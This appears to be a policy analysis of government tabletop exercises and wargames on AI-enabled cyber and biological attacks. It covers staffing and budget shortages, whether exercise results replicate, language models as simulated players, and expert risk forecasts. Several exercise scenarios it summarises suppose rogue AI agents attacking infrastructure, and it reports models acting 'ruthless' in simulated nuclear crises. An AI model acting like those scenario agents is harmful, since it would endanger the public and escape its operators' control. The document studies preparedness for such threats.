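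Planned G7 exercises may soon provide better evidence. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks, as Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*. The authorities will test their response protocols and use the results to revise their guidelines, according to UA.News' *G7 to hold exercises to counter AI-powered cyberattacks*. Private financial institutions may take part, depending on the scenario. If they do not, officials will have to guess what the banks would know and when they would share it.

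### Restricting models or pursuing attackers

The players' most consequential disagreement was over whether a government should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Players in Viral Uplift debated this directly. The main argument for restricting models is that it can stop attackers nobody has identified, whereas an intelligence agency can only pursue groups it knows about.

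How much this matters depends on the players' other question, whether AI multiplies existing threats or changes their nature. If AI mostly speeds up the work of skilled scientists, there are relatively few people to watch. But if it lets novices do what only experts could do before, there are too many possible attackers to watch, and restricting models looks more attractive.

On 26 March 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa with about 30 people, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that participants suggested limiting the development or spread of AI systems that could significantly help malicious actors cause a catastrophe. They would add defensive measures, such as hardening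 computer systems and detecting new pathogens, where necessary and feasible. But the participants were discussing possible futures up to 2030, and they didn't have to enforce the limits they proposed.

The second turn of the European exercises challenges that approach most clearly, because the officials' power over one developer stopped mattering once criminals could download an equally capable model. NTI's players raised a different objection, that broad restrictions could hold back useful research while missing the most serious risks. They preferred controls on the most dangerous steps, including the point where an attacker must turn a digital design into physical material.

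RAND's later research suggests that the two approaches work best against different attackers. In August 2026, RAND (2026) announced a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. RAND argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group or state can work around such barriers. Raising the costs of an attack, or the chance of getting caught, may deter them more. The nine measures therefore include both restrictions on AI tools and better attribution. This is analysis, not an exercise result, but it suggests that some of the players' disagreement came from having different attackers in mind.

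RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* adds that measures such as export controls and rules on cloud access only delay the spread of AI. Governments should use the delay to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI has spread.

The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by a year at most, so restricting a new model would give defenders no more than a year to prepare. That could be long enough for hospitals to fix known weaknesses in their software, but probably not long enough to build a national system for detecting new pathogens.

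The time is also more useful for stopping biological attacks than cyberattacks. Someone planning a biological attack still needs laboratory equipment and materials, which governments can control after the model has spread. A cyberattacker needs little besides computing power and an internet connection. A government can ask cloud companies to refuse service to known criminals, but it can do little about criminals who use their own computers except try to catch them and protect their likely targets.

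## Whether exercises reveal shortages of money and staff

Almost everything that players in these exercises asked for takes trained people, including catching attackers and protecting their targets. An official deciding whether to pay for a new capability would want to know what it costs, how many people it needs and how long delivery would take. Two of the most detailed public accounts, on NTI's engineered pandemic exercise and RAND's Robot Insurgency, don't give these figures for any of the capabilities or measures they call for.

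The seven capabilities and five playbooks that Smith and colleagues list differ hugely in scale. One entry, a private channel to Beijing, might need a few diplomats and a secure line, whereas another, backup systems for finance, food and health care, could take years and cost billions. Severance and colleagues want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund a comprehensive research programme on safeguards, but don't estimate its cost. Cost may have influenced how feasible their players found each measure, but the ratings don't separate technical difficulty from expense.

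RAND's summaries of the Viral Uplift exercises (Shenk and colleagues) and the European exercises (Shamir and colleagues) also list priorities without figures, though summaries might omit such details.

Players noticed some shortages. NTI's group said many legitimate biotechnology suppliers couldn't afford to detect attempts to get around their screening. The European officials found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. After an exercise on cyber threats from foreign states, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* recommended improving national capacity to respond to incidents. A discussion can point to a shortage, but a budget office also needs to know how large it is.

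### Why a discussion hides scarcity

In the Robot Insurgency sessions, players wanted the government to analyse the AI agents, trace their owner, work out whether the attack was deliberate, plan a counterattack and choose which machines to shut down. All five jobs need specialists in AI and computer networks, and probably many of the same ones. Players in a discussion can assign the same engineers to all five jobs without noticing, but in a real crisis someone would have to decide which job came first.

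Few of the players were likely to know how many engineers there were. Of the 50 participants in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues name the departments from which they invited current officials, and these don't include the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA. A former Treasury official could argue well about whether to disconnect a power grid without knowing how many people the government could send to restore power.

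The format also makes options look more available than they may be. Players choose among options their fictional staffs have prepared, so they can reasonably assume someone has checked that these are possible. The exercise skips the week between the two turns, when requests for help would pile up and the people answering them would get tired.

In NTI's exercise, the shortages were built into the model behind the scenario, so players could do nothing about them. The model assumes that the world can give 4 million people a day a single-dose vaccine, so vaccinating its population of 7.9 billion would take more than five years. It also limits the number of ventilators, which it estimates from intensive care beds, but has no separate limit on the staff who operate them. A health minister might have identified the vaccination rate or a lack of nurses as the most urgent problem, but no player had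 that role.

CSIS's game about American ports is an exception, because its limited supply of tokens forced players to choose. But the tokens didn't represent any agency's actual money or staff, so the game couldn't show whether the country had enough of either.

### What governments actually have

Testimony and budget documents give a better idea of the resources a real response would start with. The first to face an attack on a town's water supply or emergency services may be a local government with nobody to deal with it. Darby (2026), the chief information officer of Tennessee, told a House subcommittee on 21 May 2026 that many local governments in her state had no dedicated IT staff, and that some had relied on part-time or shared workers to manage critical systems.

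Tennessee had received about $21 million over four rounds of the federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which helped it protect nearly 90,000 computers and other devices and train more than 21,000 local government employees. Darby said that the state could have made good use of several times as much money. At the time of the hearing, the programme was close to expiring, and state officials were asking Congress to renew it. State funding can also change sharply. Florida's grant programme for local governments had $30 million, $40 million and then $15 million in its three most recent funding cycles.

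Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, wrote in testimony submitted alongside Darby's that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in the past year, and that New York's agencies and local governments were getting less help from it. CISA and its parent department were also sending the states less threat intelligence, and of lower quality. The federal government had cancelled funding for a centre that helps state and local governments share information about attacks.

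Ahern works for a Democratic governor and criticises the Trump administration at length, so he isn't a neutral judge of the consequences. But Darby, from Republican-led Tennessee, also asked Congress to expand CISA's free services and address any gaps left by cuts at the information-sharing centre.

The Robot Insurgency sessions began in spring 2025. If RAND repeated them today, players wouldn't learn from the scenario that CISA had lost so many people. A well-informed player could raise the issue, because the instructions are to assume that the world is much as it is now. But a group that didn't know about the losses could recommend the same response as before.

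CISA helps defend networks, but RAND's players and the European officials wanted specialists who could examine AI models. Those specialists would be closer to the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 roundtable of about 50 experts that did not involve a simulated crisis. Participants worried that CAISI lacked the staff and resources to interpret advanced AI for the rest of government.

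Egan, Michaels and Withers give a more precise estimate in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They trace CAISI's funding up to 1 November 2025 and propose a larger budget.

| Period | Amount | Status on 1 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| July 2024 | $10 million from a government technology fund | Awarded, but such grants usually have to be repaid. The fund had transferred almost 60%, and NIST had repaid 20% |
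| Fiscal year 2025 | $10 million | Implied, because Congress extended the previous year's funding |
| Fiscal year 2026 | $6 million for CAISI in the Senate's version | Proposed, with Congress still debating |
| Each year under the plan | $59.2 million | Recommended by Egan and colleagues |

For the same fiscal year, the president proposed cutting NIST's whole budget by almost a third, and the House proposed a smaller cut. Neither proposal had become law by that date.

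Egan and colleagues propose funding 100 staff, including ten specialists in cyber threats and ten in biological ones. They estimate each employee would cost about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would employ 29 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside contracts. A treasury could use this plan to set a budget, which it couldn't do with a request for "rapid AI analysis". But the plan doesn't show how many models or incidents ten cyber specialists could handle in a week, so we can't tell from it whether ten would be enough in a crisis.

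### How a staff shortage grows

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what such a test would need to capture. Suppose that a national agency has 40 incident response teams and each takes ten days to deal with a case. If the teams start on different days, they close 4 cases a day between them. During a wave of attacks, 6 new cases arrive every day. When arrivals outpace the teams, the number of cases waiting is

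$$\text{waiting} = \text{days} \times \left(\text{arrivals per day} - \frac{\text{teams}}{\text{days per case}}\right)$$

The queue grows by 2 cases a day, so 60 victims are waiting for a team after 30 days. With a third fewer teams, the agency closes only about 2.7 cases a day, and about 100 victims are waiting after the same period. The staffing cut increases the delay proportionally more than the queue. A hospital that asked for help on day 30 would wait 15 days if the agency had all 40 teams, but more than five weeks if it had lost a third of them.

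In a quiet month with 2 new cases a day, neither version of the agency would have a lasting queue. A government could therefore lose a third of its teams and notice little difference until the next wave. A tabletop exercise about a single attack resembles the quiet month, because a team is always free.

A surge could also be much larger than this one. In another invented case, suppose a privacy regulator that normally receives 200 reports of data breaches a month gets 850 in 16 days, about eight times the usual daily rate. Even if its staff could process 400 reports a month, they would finish those 16 days with more than 600 outstanding.

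Processing a report takes much less work than sending a team to rebuild a network, but response teams can face surges too. New York's incident response team for local governments handled 145 incidents in 2025 and 157 in 2026 by 8 May, about three times as many per day. Ahern attributes the increase partly to a new law that requires local governments to report incidents. Some of the additional cases may therefore be minor ones that would previously have gone unreported, but the team still has to look at them.

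No government is likely to keep eight times its normal staff on standby for a surge. Besides testing whether the agency needs more people, an exercise should therefore make officials decide which victims to help first, which work to stop, and which staff they could borrow from companies, the armed forces or other countries.

### Exercises with limited resources

Organisers could start by giving players a budget and a list of prices. With $100 million to spend on preparation, for example, players could fund Egan and colleagues' plan for CAISI for one year and have about $41 million left, slightly less than twice what Tennessee received over four rounds of federal grants. Players who also wanted backup power stations and a national stockpile of medicines would have to give something up, and their choices would show priorities that an unlimited list of requests cannot.

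Hiring experienced responders takes time even when there is money to pay them, so players also need a staff roster. Each team could have a card. A player would hand it over when sending the team to an incident and get it back only when the work would be finished. The cards should represent only available staff, excluding vacancies, people on holiday and those already working on another case. If possible, the time for each job should be estimated from drills or past incidents.

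The roster matters most when several victims need help at once. *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, outlines an exercise held on 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. In its scenario, opportunistic attackers strike a company called Novatrade Capital, a state-sponsored attacker also appears, and the main target is an airport. This scenario would suit a shared roster, because the airport and the company might both need the country's few specialists in attacks on AI systems. The players would have to decide which victim to help first and explain the choice to the other.

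Equipment should also take as long to arrive as it would in reality. Darby asked Congress for an emergency cybersecurity fund that could approve spending in days instead of months. If players in the Robot Insurgency scenario ordered equipment through a process that took months, it wouldn't arrive before the second turn a week later. They would have to manage with what the government owned when the attack began. Organisers could then let them replay the year before the crisis and buy the equipment in time.

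These rules require someone to collect the prices and rosters, and an agency may not want outsiders to see how few people it has. Inaccurate prices could lead players to the wrong priorities. Players might also spend two hours on arithmetic and never find out that they disagree about who is in charge. It therefore makes sense to hold a simple discussion first and add resource limits once organisers know which decisions matter.

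### When more staff would not help

Some of the problems players faced had little to do with staff shortages. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, private companies held much of the information about the attack, and the government had no reliable way to shut down selected machines. More analysts would achieve little if the companies refused to share their data.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents for the US government, lacked both resources and legal power. Egan and colleagues write that it completed only three major investigations after 2021, partly because its members worked part-time and had few resources. When it examined Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies, firms became reluctant to share information and the board could not compel them to. Full-time staff would have eased the shortage of resources but would not have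 given the board that power. By early 2025 the administration had dismissed the board's members.

MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, surveyed 100 federal cybersecurity professionals in July and August 2026, with funding from two companies that sell cybersecurity services. When asked what stood in the way of stronger defences, 51% chose budgets or competing priorities and 45% chose a shortage of specialist skills. In a separate question on critical infrastructure, 90% called unclear ownership a major barrier. Because the questions differed, these percentages don't show that ownership matters more than money. But if everyone answered both questions, at least 41 respondents chose budgets or competing priorities and also called unclear ownership a major barrier.

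Missing authority can also look like a staff shortage. In the invented example, suppose each team spends four of its ten days on a case waiting for the victim to hand over computer records. If a new law made victims provide them immediately, a case would take six days, and the 40 teams could close 6.7 cases a day. The agency could then keep up with the wave of attacks without hiring anyone. Without the law, it would need 60 teams. Alternatively, if one official had to approve the closing of every case and could approve only three a day, even 60 teams could close no more than three cases a day.

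But new powers can create work. New York's reporting law gave the state a much better picture of attacks on local governments, with 202 mandatory reports by 8 May 2026, but staff have to read and act on them. A lack of staff can also cause a lack of information. Ahern links the decline in CISA's threat intelligence to the agency's loss of staff. A government that gives its agencies more authority while cutting their staff may collect warnings that the remaining staff have no time to act on.

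Better tools can partly make up for staff shortages. Ahern compares two similar intrusions in New York counties in 2024. A county with a state-provided monitoring service detected and removed the intruder in 37 minutes, while a county without it took two days. New York chose these examples to promote its programme, and two cases can't show how much time the service usually saves. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that AI will take over some of the early sorting and response work, but notes that the strongest results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects.

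A government choosing between more teams, a new legal power and better software therefore needs to know why a case takes ten days. Players in a discussion exercise can suggest reasons, but a drill or a review of past cases can separately measure the time teams spend working and waiting.

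## Whether a repeated exercise gives the same result

If a government hires more response teams because players in an exercise asked for them, it is assuming that other players would have done the same. Organisers of exercises on AI misuse have published little that could be used to check this assumption. RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions come closest to allowing a check, because RAND ran the scenario four times and counted the participants.

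| Run | Principals | Staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Officials among all players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 of 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 of 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 of 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 of 11 |

The principals and staff were the 17 current or former US officials among the 50 players. Eleven of them played in the fourth run. The other three runs had six officials among 39 players, so much of what those groups asked for is what analysts think a cabinet would need.

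Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion. This probably improved the sessions, but the fourth group therefore differed from the first both in its members and in what they read. If the officials had been the only group to raise a particular problem, nobody could tell whether their experience or the new wording led them to notice it.

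These conditions limit what "all four groups agreed" can mean. For example, at least some players in every session argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably take AI-enabled defences, but that would be true even if only four people out of 50, one in each session, had argued it.

Agreement between whole groups is stronger evidence, but four is a small number of groups. If only half of all possible groups would raise a certain point, four groups chosen at random would still all raise it one time in 16. Agreement among all four therefore suggests that a point isn't rare, but doesn't show whether nearly every group would raise it or only a little over half. RAND also didn't choose its players at random, but invited people who worked on AI policy or whose agencies AI might affect, partly on the recommendation of other invitees and its own experts.

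A group of officials and a group of mostly junior analysts both concluded that the government would need China's help against the rogue AI agents, so that conclusion probably doesn't depend much on a player's seniority.

### Designers, facilitators and analysts

The people who write and run an exercise can change its result as much as the players can. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each developed a "Cold War Game" in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. Emery thinks this was mainly because the social scientists' game was more realistic and engaged the players' emotions. The two divisions also employed different kinds of people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. But someone who saw only one of the games could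 have badly misjudged how leaders would treat nuclear weapons.

A facilitator affects the result by letting one argument continue and cutting another short. Group dynamics also affect it. If a former deputy secretary speaks first and everyone defers to her, the group won't debate a question that might otherwise have divided it. RAND's analysts treat disagreement as a sign of a key issue, so they could find fewer key issues in a deferential group than in a more outspoken one, even if members of both privately disagreed just as much.

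The list of key issues also varies with the analysts who draw it up. Two people can label the same notes independently to measure how much it varies.

Suppose there are 20 notes, and each coder decides whether each note describes a key issue. They agree on 16 notes, or 80%. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each coder calls half of the notes key issues, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance, it is

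$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Suppose instead that each coder calls 18 of the 20 notes key issues, and each leaves out a different two. They still agree on 16 notes, or 80%. But two people who each labelled 90% of the notes key issues at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is about −0.11. The 80% agreement would show only that both coders call almost everything a key issue.

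Smith and colleagues report no such figure, and Mengesha and colleagues rated each capability at most twice, which is too few ratings to measure agreement well. Having a second analyst code the notes is much easier than assembling another dozen officials, so there is little reason not to do it. A high kappa would show only that the analysts interpreted the notes similarly, though, and another group of players might have produced very different notes.

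### Experiments with many teams

Organisers have to repeat an exercise unchanged to test whether different groups reach the same result. They can also test what causes a result by writing two versions that differ in one detail and randomly assigning groups to them. Random assignment tends to spread officials, analysts and domineering personalities across both versions, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the detail probably caused the difference.

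Testing whether a change to a scenario affects what groups decide takes many groups. If quick attribution cut the share of groups preparing for war with China from 60% to 30%, an experiment would need about 40 groups for each of the two versions to have a good chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards. That is 80 sessions on one scenario, more than RAND had run on all its scenarios by October 2025.

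Researchers have run experiments of this size on nuclear crises. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a game with 580 players to study how new technologies affect the risk of nuclear war. *International Crisis Stability War Game*, Schneider's archive record of the game, describes teams of three to five people who made two separate moves, with no opposing team and no umpire to decide the consequences. The game had four versions, which differed in the cyber weaknesses of nuclear command systems and in the means of attacking them. In total, 115 teams took part at sites from Stanford to Argentina, with 27 to 30 teams playing each version. Schneider and colleagues found that uncertainty and fear about cyber weaknesses gave teams no immediate incentive to strike first.

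The gender make-up of the teams may also have mattered. In the first scenario, 15 of 32 all-male teams put nuclear forces on alert, compared with 3 of 14 mostly female teams. With so few teams, this gap could be due to chance, but four sessions would be too few to reveal it at all.

Reddie and Goldblum used a game called SIGNAL to study whether nuclear weapons with more limited, "tailored" effects make nuclear use more likely. SIGNAL removes several sources of variation. It has invented countries, few random events and no umpire, according to slides from Connections UK, a wargaming conference. Nuclear use did not differ significantly between 210 games without tailored weapons and 216 games with them. But the same researchers got a different answer from a survey experiment, in which tailored weapons did seem to make nuclear use more likely.

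In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that changing what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Finding no effect is informative only if there are enough games to detect one.

None of these experiments was about AI misuse, but they show that researchers can test crisis decisions with many teams. The drawback is that a game with fixed rules limits players to the moves its designers thought of, while a player in a RAND exercise can object that the plan under discussion won't work.

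### How the Pentagon checks its wargames

The US military has far more experience with wargames than any AI institute, but it has not solved these problems either. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) found ten sets of quality guidance in use across the Department of Defense. They shared 13 principles, but there was no single standard. Officials defended the variety, saying that different problems need different games.

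Those officials also told GAO that every wargame is somewhat vulnerable to bias, for instance if its design makes a particular conclusion likely. Some thought that contractors had a financial reason to please the sponsor, and that internal teams might avoid results that would embarrass their superiors. One military command suspected that an aerospace company was using a wargame to promote systems it sold. Several games run by the same company might agree only because they share a bias.

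Having an independent team repeat the game would be a better check, but the team would need access to the original. GAO found that the department kept wargame data in separate systems that didn't share it. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, which direct US forces by region or function, said they lacked the resources for their wargaming needs. The Naval War College could meet only about 40% of the demand for its games, so it is unlikely to rerun an old one just to check the result.

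GAO made ten recommendations, and its latest update lists seven as open, including those on sharing data and keeping a common calendar of games. The three closed recommendations concern training and qualifications for wargaming staff in the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force.

### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build very powerful AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. The teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which amount to almost 200 hours of play.

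Much of the game concerns competition between states and companies, but misuse came up constantly. Teams hacked each other, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Victims often learned of it only near the end, after they had lost their lead. Governments mostly reacted late to problems the companies' technology had caused. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but agreements they drafted hastily in the closing turns often broke down.

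From this, Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should start early on verifiable agreements, and should study drastic options such as nationalising AI companies before they need them. They also advise decision-makers to allow for great uncertainty even when planning only a few years ahead.

The advice is reasonable, but the 43 games are weaker evidence for it than they might seem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players' choice not to act is informative, but the rules guaranteed that delay would cause trouble. The game also offered teams hacking tools and secret moves, so it isn't surprising that they used them.

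The three facilitators had helped to design the game, co-wrote the study and regularly exchanged lessons, so they weren't independent observers. They sometimes ruled differently, for example on what happened when a government tried to nationalise a company. They filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For many of the others they had to rely on memory, and people tend to remember the most dramatic games best.

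The players were also similar in important ways. At least 39 games included people with expert knowledge of AI or AI governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect the players' own views. They also noticed that players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on regulation and markets.

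The Intelligence Rising team would like other teams to develop and run their own games on AI futures so that everyone can compare the lessons. If a game with different designers and players also ended in stolen models and broken agreements, that would be much better evidence than a 44th game of Intelligence Rising.

### AI systems as players

Some researchers hope that AI players could make exercises affordable to repeat. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that AI could make wargames cheaper and introduce standards for replicating them. Hogan and Brennen's *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system in which language models can play every part, including the moderator. It can run a tabletop exercise on an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more.

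Hogan and Brennen also used Snow Globe to simulate a dispute between two invented countries, running it 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders had instructions to avoid it at all costs, 4 times when one was willing to go to war, and 14 times when both were. Nobody could assemble enough real cabinets to repeat an exercise this often. But the results reflect how a language model follows instructions, and Hogan and Brennen themselves warn against trusting the raw probabilities.

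Repeating an AI game measures only the software's reliability, which can be poor. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter most models' answers more than their built-in randomness did. Newer models may be steadier. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which models become more deterministic as they become more capable. But if a model playing a minister ordered a shutdown in all 20 runs when real ministers would have split evenly, its consistency would hide the disagreement that the organisers needed to find.

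Early comparisons of language models with people gave mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in a simulated US–China crisis near Taiwan. The models simulated whole teams, playing 80 games for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively.

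The simulated players also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". Describing a whole team as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. In Snow Globe, however, the leaders' instructions had a large effect, perhaps because they set explicit goals, while Lamparth and colleagues described only the players' characters.

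These models are now very old, but newer ones still choose differently from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of US business students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about the same as the second-round result.

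Solopova and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. It was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 with the students included. Even a large disagreement between the students and the models would barely change the average, because the students counted as only one of seven participants. The students were not officials, and because the study has only one set of their decisions, it can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

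The choice of model can also determine the result. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that models in simulated nuclear crises had "personalities" strikingly like those an earlier study had found in older models. In the earlier study, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's were highly cooperative. Researchers could therefore get the same result every time they repeated an exercise with one company's models, and the opposite result with another's. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends such experiments for generating hypotheses and examining mechanisms, but not as a substitute for research on people.

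It may be more useful to keep the human players and let AI play only their opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia in a crisis over an Arctic drilling platform. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged how realistic it was.

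They found its behaviour coherent, and some of its moves divided the allies in plausible ways. But they thought it was too rational, and it never made a direct nuclear threat. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there. The organisers' instructions had penalised escalation, which probably explains some of its caution. Wolfe suggests giving future versions a profile of the Russian leadership, including what might provoke it. The AI might then seem more like Moscow, but its reactions to provocation would reflect the profile writer's theory of Vladimir Putin. A newer model would probably get more facts right, but it would be just as hard to check whether Russia would really behave that way, a difficulty Wolfe acknowledges.

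In July 2026, members of Congress played a game against Red Kraken, an agent that took the role of China. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. CSIS makes the bolder claim that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One session with three moves can't establish this, because nobody knows what Chinese officials would have done in the same position.

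CSIS has a better argument for using such agents in many games. It proposes varying the warning time, the order of the attacks and how much private companies cooperate. An agent with fixed settings could face dozens of groups of lawmakers without getting tired or learning from the previous game. Organisers could then attribute more of the difference between games to the lawmakers or the conditions, even if the agent imitated China poorly.

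### When variety is useful

Many organisers would object that they never meant their exercises to give the same result twice. Smith and colleagues sought players with different backgrounds, who would notice different problems. The warning about compromised telecommunications came from only one Robot Insurgency session, but engineers can investigate it whether or not another group would have thought of it.

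This is a good defence of claims that something could happen or might be worth preparing for. But the number of groups matters even for those claims. If a quarter of all groups would raise a certain problem, there is a 32% chance that four groups would all miss it. With ten groups, the number in RAND's Viral Uplift series, the chance is 6%. Organisers could therefore report whether later groups were still raising new problems, because if they were, the list of problems is probably far from complete.

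The defence doesn't cover claims about how common or important something is. The Viral Uplift players ranked early warning as the most important capability to develop, but a different mix of scientists and security officials might have ranked it third. The defence also doesn't cover claims that a new capability would change what officials decide, because testing those claims requires comparing groups that have the capability with groups that don't. Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies would be best by looking for trends across many runs of the same scenario. To do that, they would have to stop adjusting the scenario between runs, or at least record which group saw which version.

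The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues that experiments can have strict rules and still allow great creativity, as chess does. But strict rules can prevent players from proposing new options, which they sometimes need to do in an open discussion. Organisers could first use sessions like RAND's to produce a list of possible responses to an attack. Then, in an experiment, they could give that list to 80 groups, tell half of them who the attacker is, and count how many choose each response.

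## Whether expert estimates are too optimistic or too pessimistic

Running 80 sessions to measure one effect would take years, but a treasury that has to set its budget this spring can ask specialists for numerical estimates. One adviser might call an AI-enabled epidemic "a serious risk" and another might call it "unlikely", even though both mean a 2% chance each year. If two advisers write down 2% and 0.1%, the treasury can see that their estimates differ by a factor of 20 and ask them why. It can also combine the figures, and check years later which adviser was closer.

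Checking whether expert estimates are too optimistic or too pessimistic is useful because a government that knew its advisers usually erred in one direction could correct for it. An estimate is too optimistic if it made things look safer than they were, regardless of the forecaster's mood. For example, an estimate that AI will take ten years to learn a dangerous skill is too optimistic if AI learns it in one.

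### How researchers collect the numbers

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated catastrophic risks between June and October 2022. Participants first forecast alone, so that they wouldn't simply defer to whoever spoke first, and were encouraged to write down their reasons. The organisers then sorted them into teams, which discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Each team wrote up the strongest case for its median forecast, the reasons for plausible higher and lower ones, and the points it couldn't settle. The organisers then took the median of each group's final forecasts.

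A Delphi study follows similar steps, but participants usually stay anonymous and see a summary of each other's answers between rounds instead of meeting.

The choice of average can change the result a lot. If five experts give risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 4.3%, nearly all of it from one person. The mean is misleading if that person is badly wrong, but the median ignores anything they know that the others don't.

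Much of the argument in the tournament was about base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened before, and forecasters normally start from it. Participants disagreed about how far back to look and whether to count attempted and suspected attacks with biological weapons or only confirmed ones. Most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, so their base rate for most questions on biological weapons was zero.

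A forecast of zero is too low for anything that could happen. One old rule for such cases estimates the yearly chance of an event that has occurred in $k$ of the past $n$ years as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

According to Williams, no past biological weapon is suspected of having killed 100,000 people. Counting from 80 years ago, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 82 chance of such an event each year, or about 1.2%. Counting from 30 years ago, it gives 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. Neither period contains such an event, so the difference comes entirely from the forecaster's choice of starting date.

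Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the worst outcomes after discussing them. After the tournament, the median expert on biological risk gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Yet when Williams compared forecasts of attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the experts' median was zero, slightly lower than the superforecasters'. The experts' two answers are consistent if most of the danger comes after 2050. Williams suggests other explanations, including that people hadn't connected their overall estimates to particular ways a disaster might happen. Only seven biological risk experts answered the final survey, so one or two of them could have changed the median a lot. Comparing answers like this can at least reveal problems with the estimates before 2050.

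### When AI moved faster than the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants forecast when large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would reach particular abilities, and how each ability would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

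One of the abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about why an experiment with viruses has gone wrong and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

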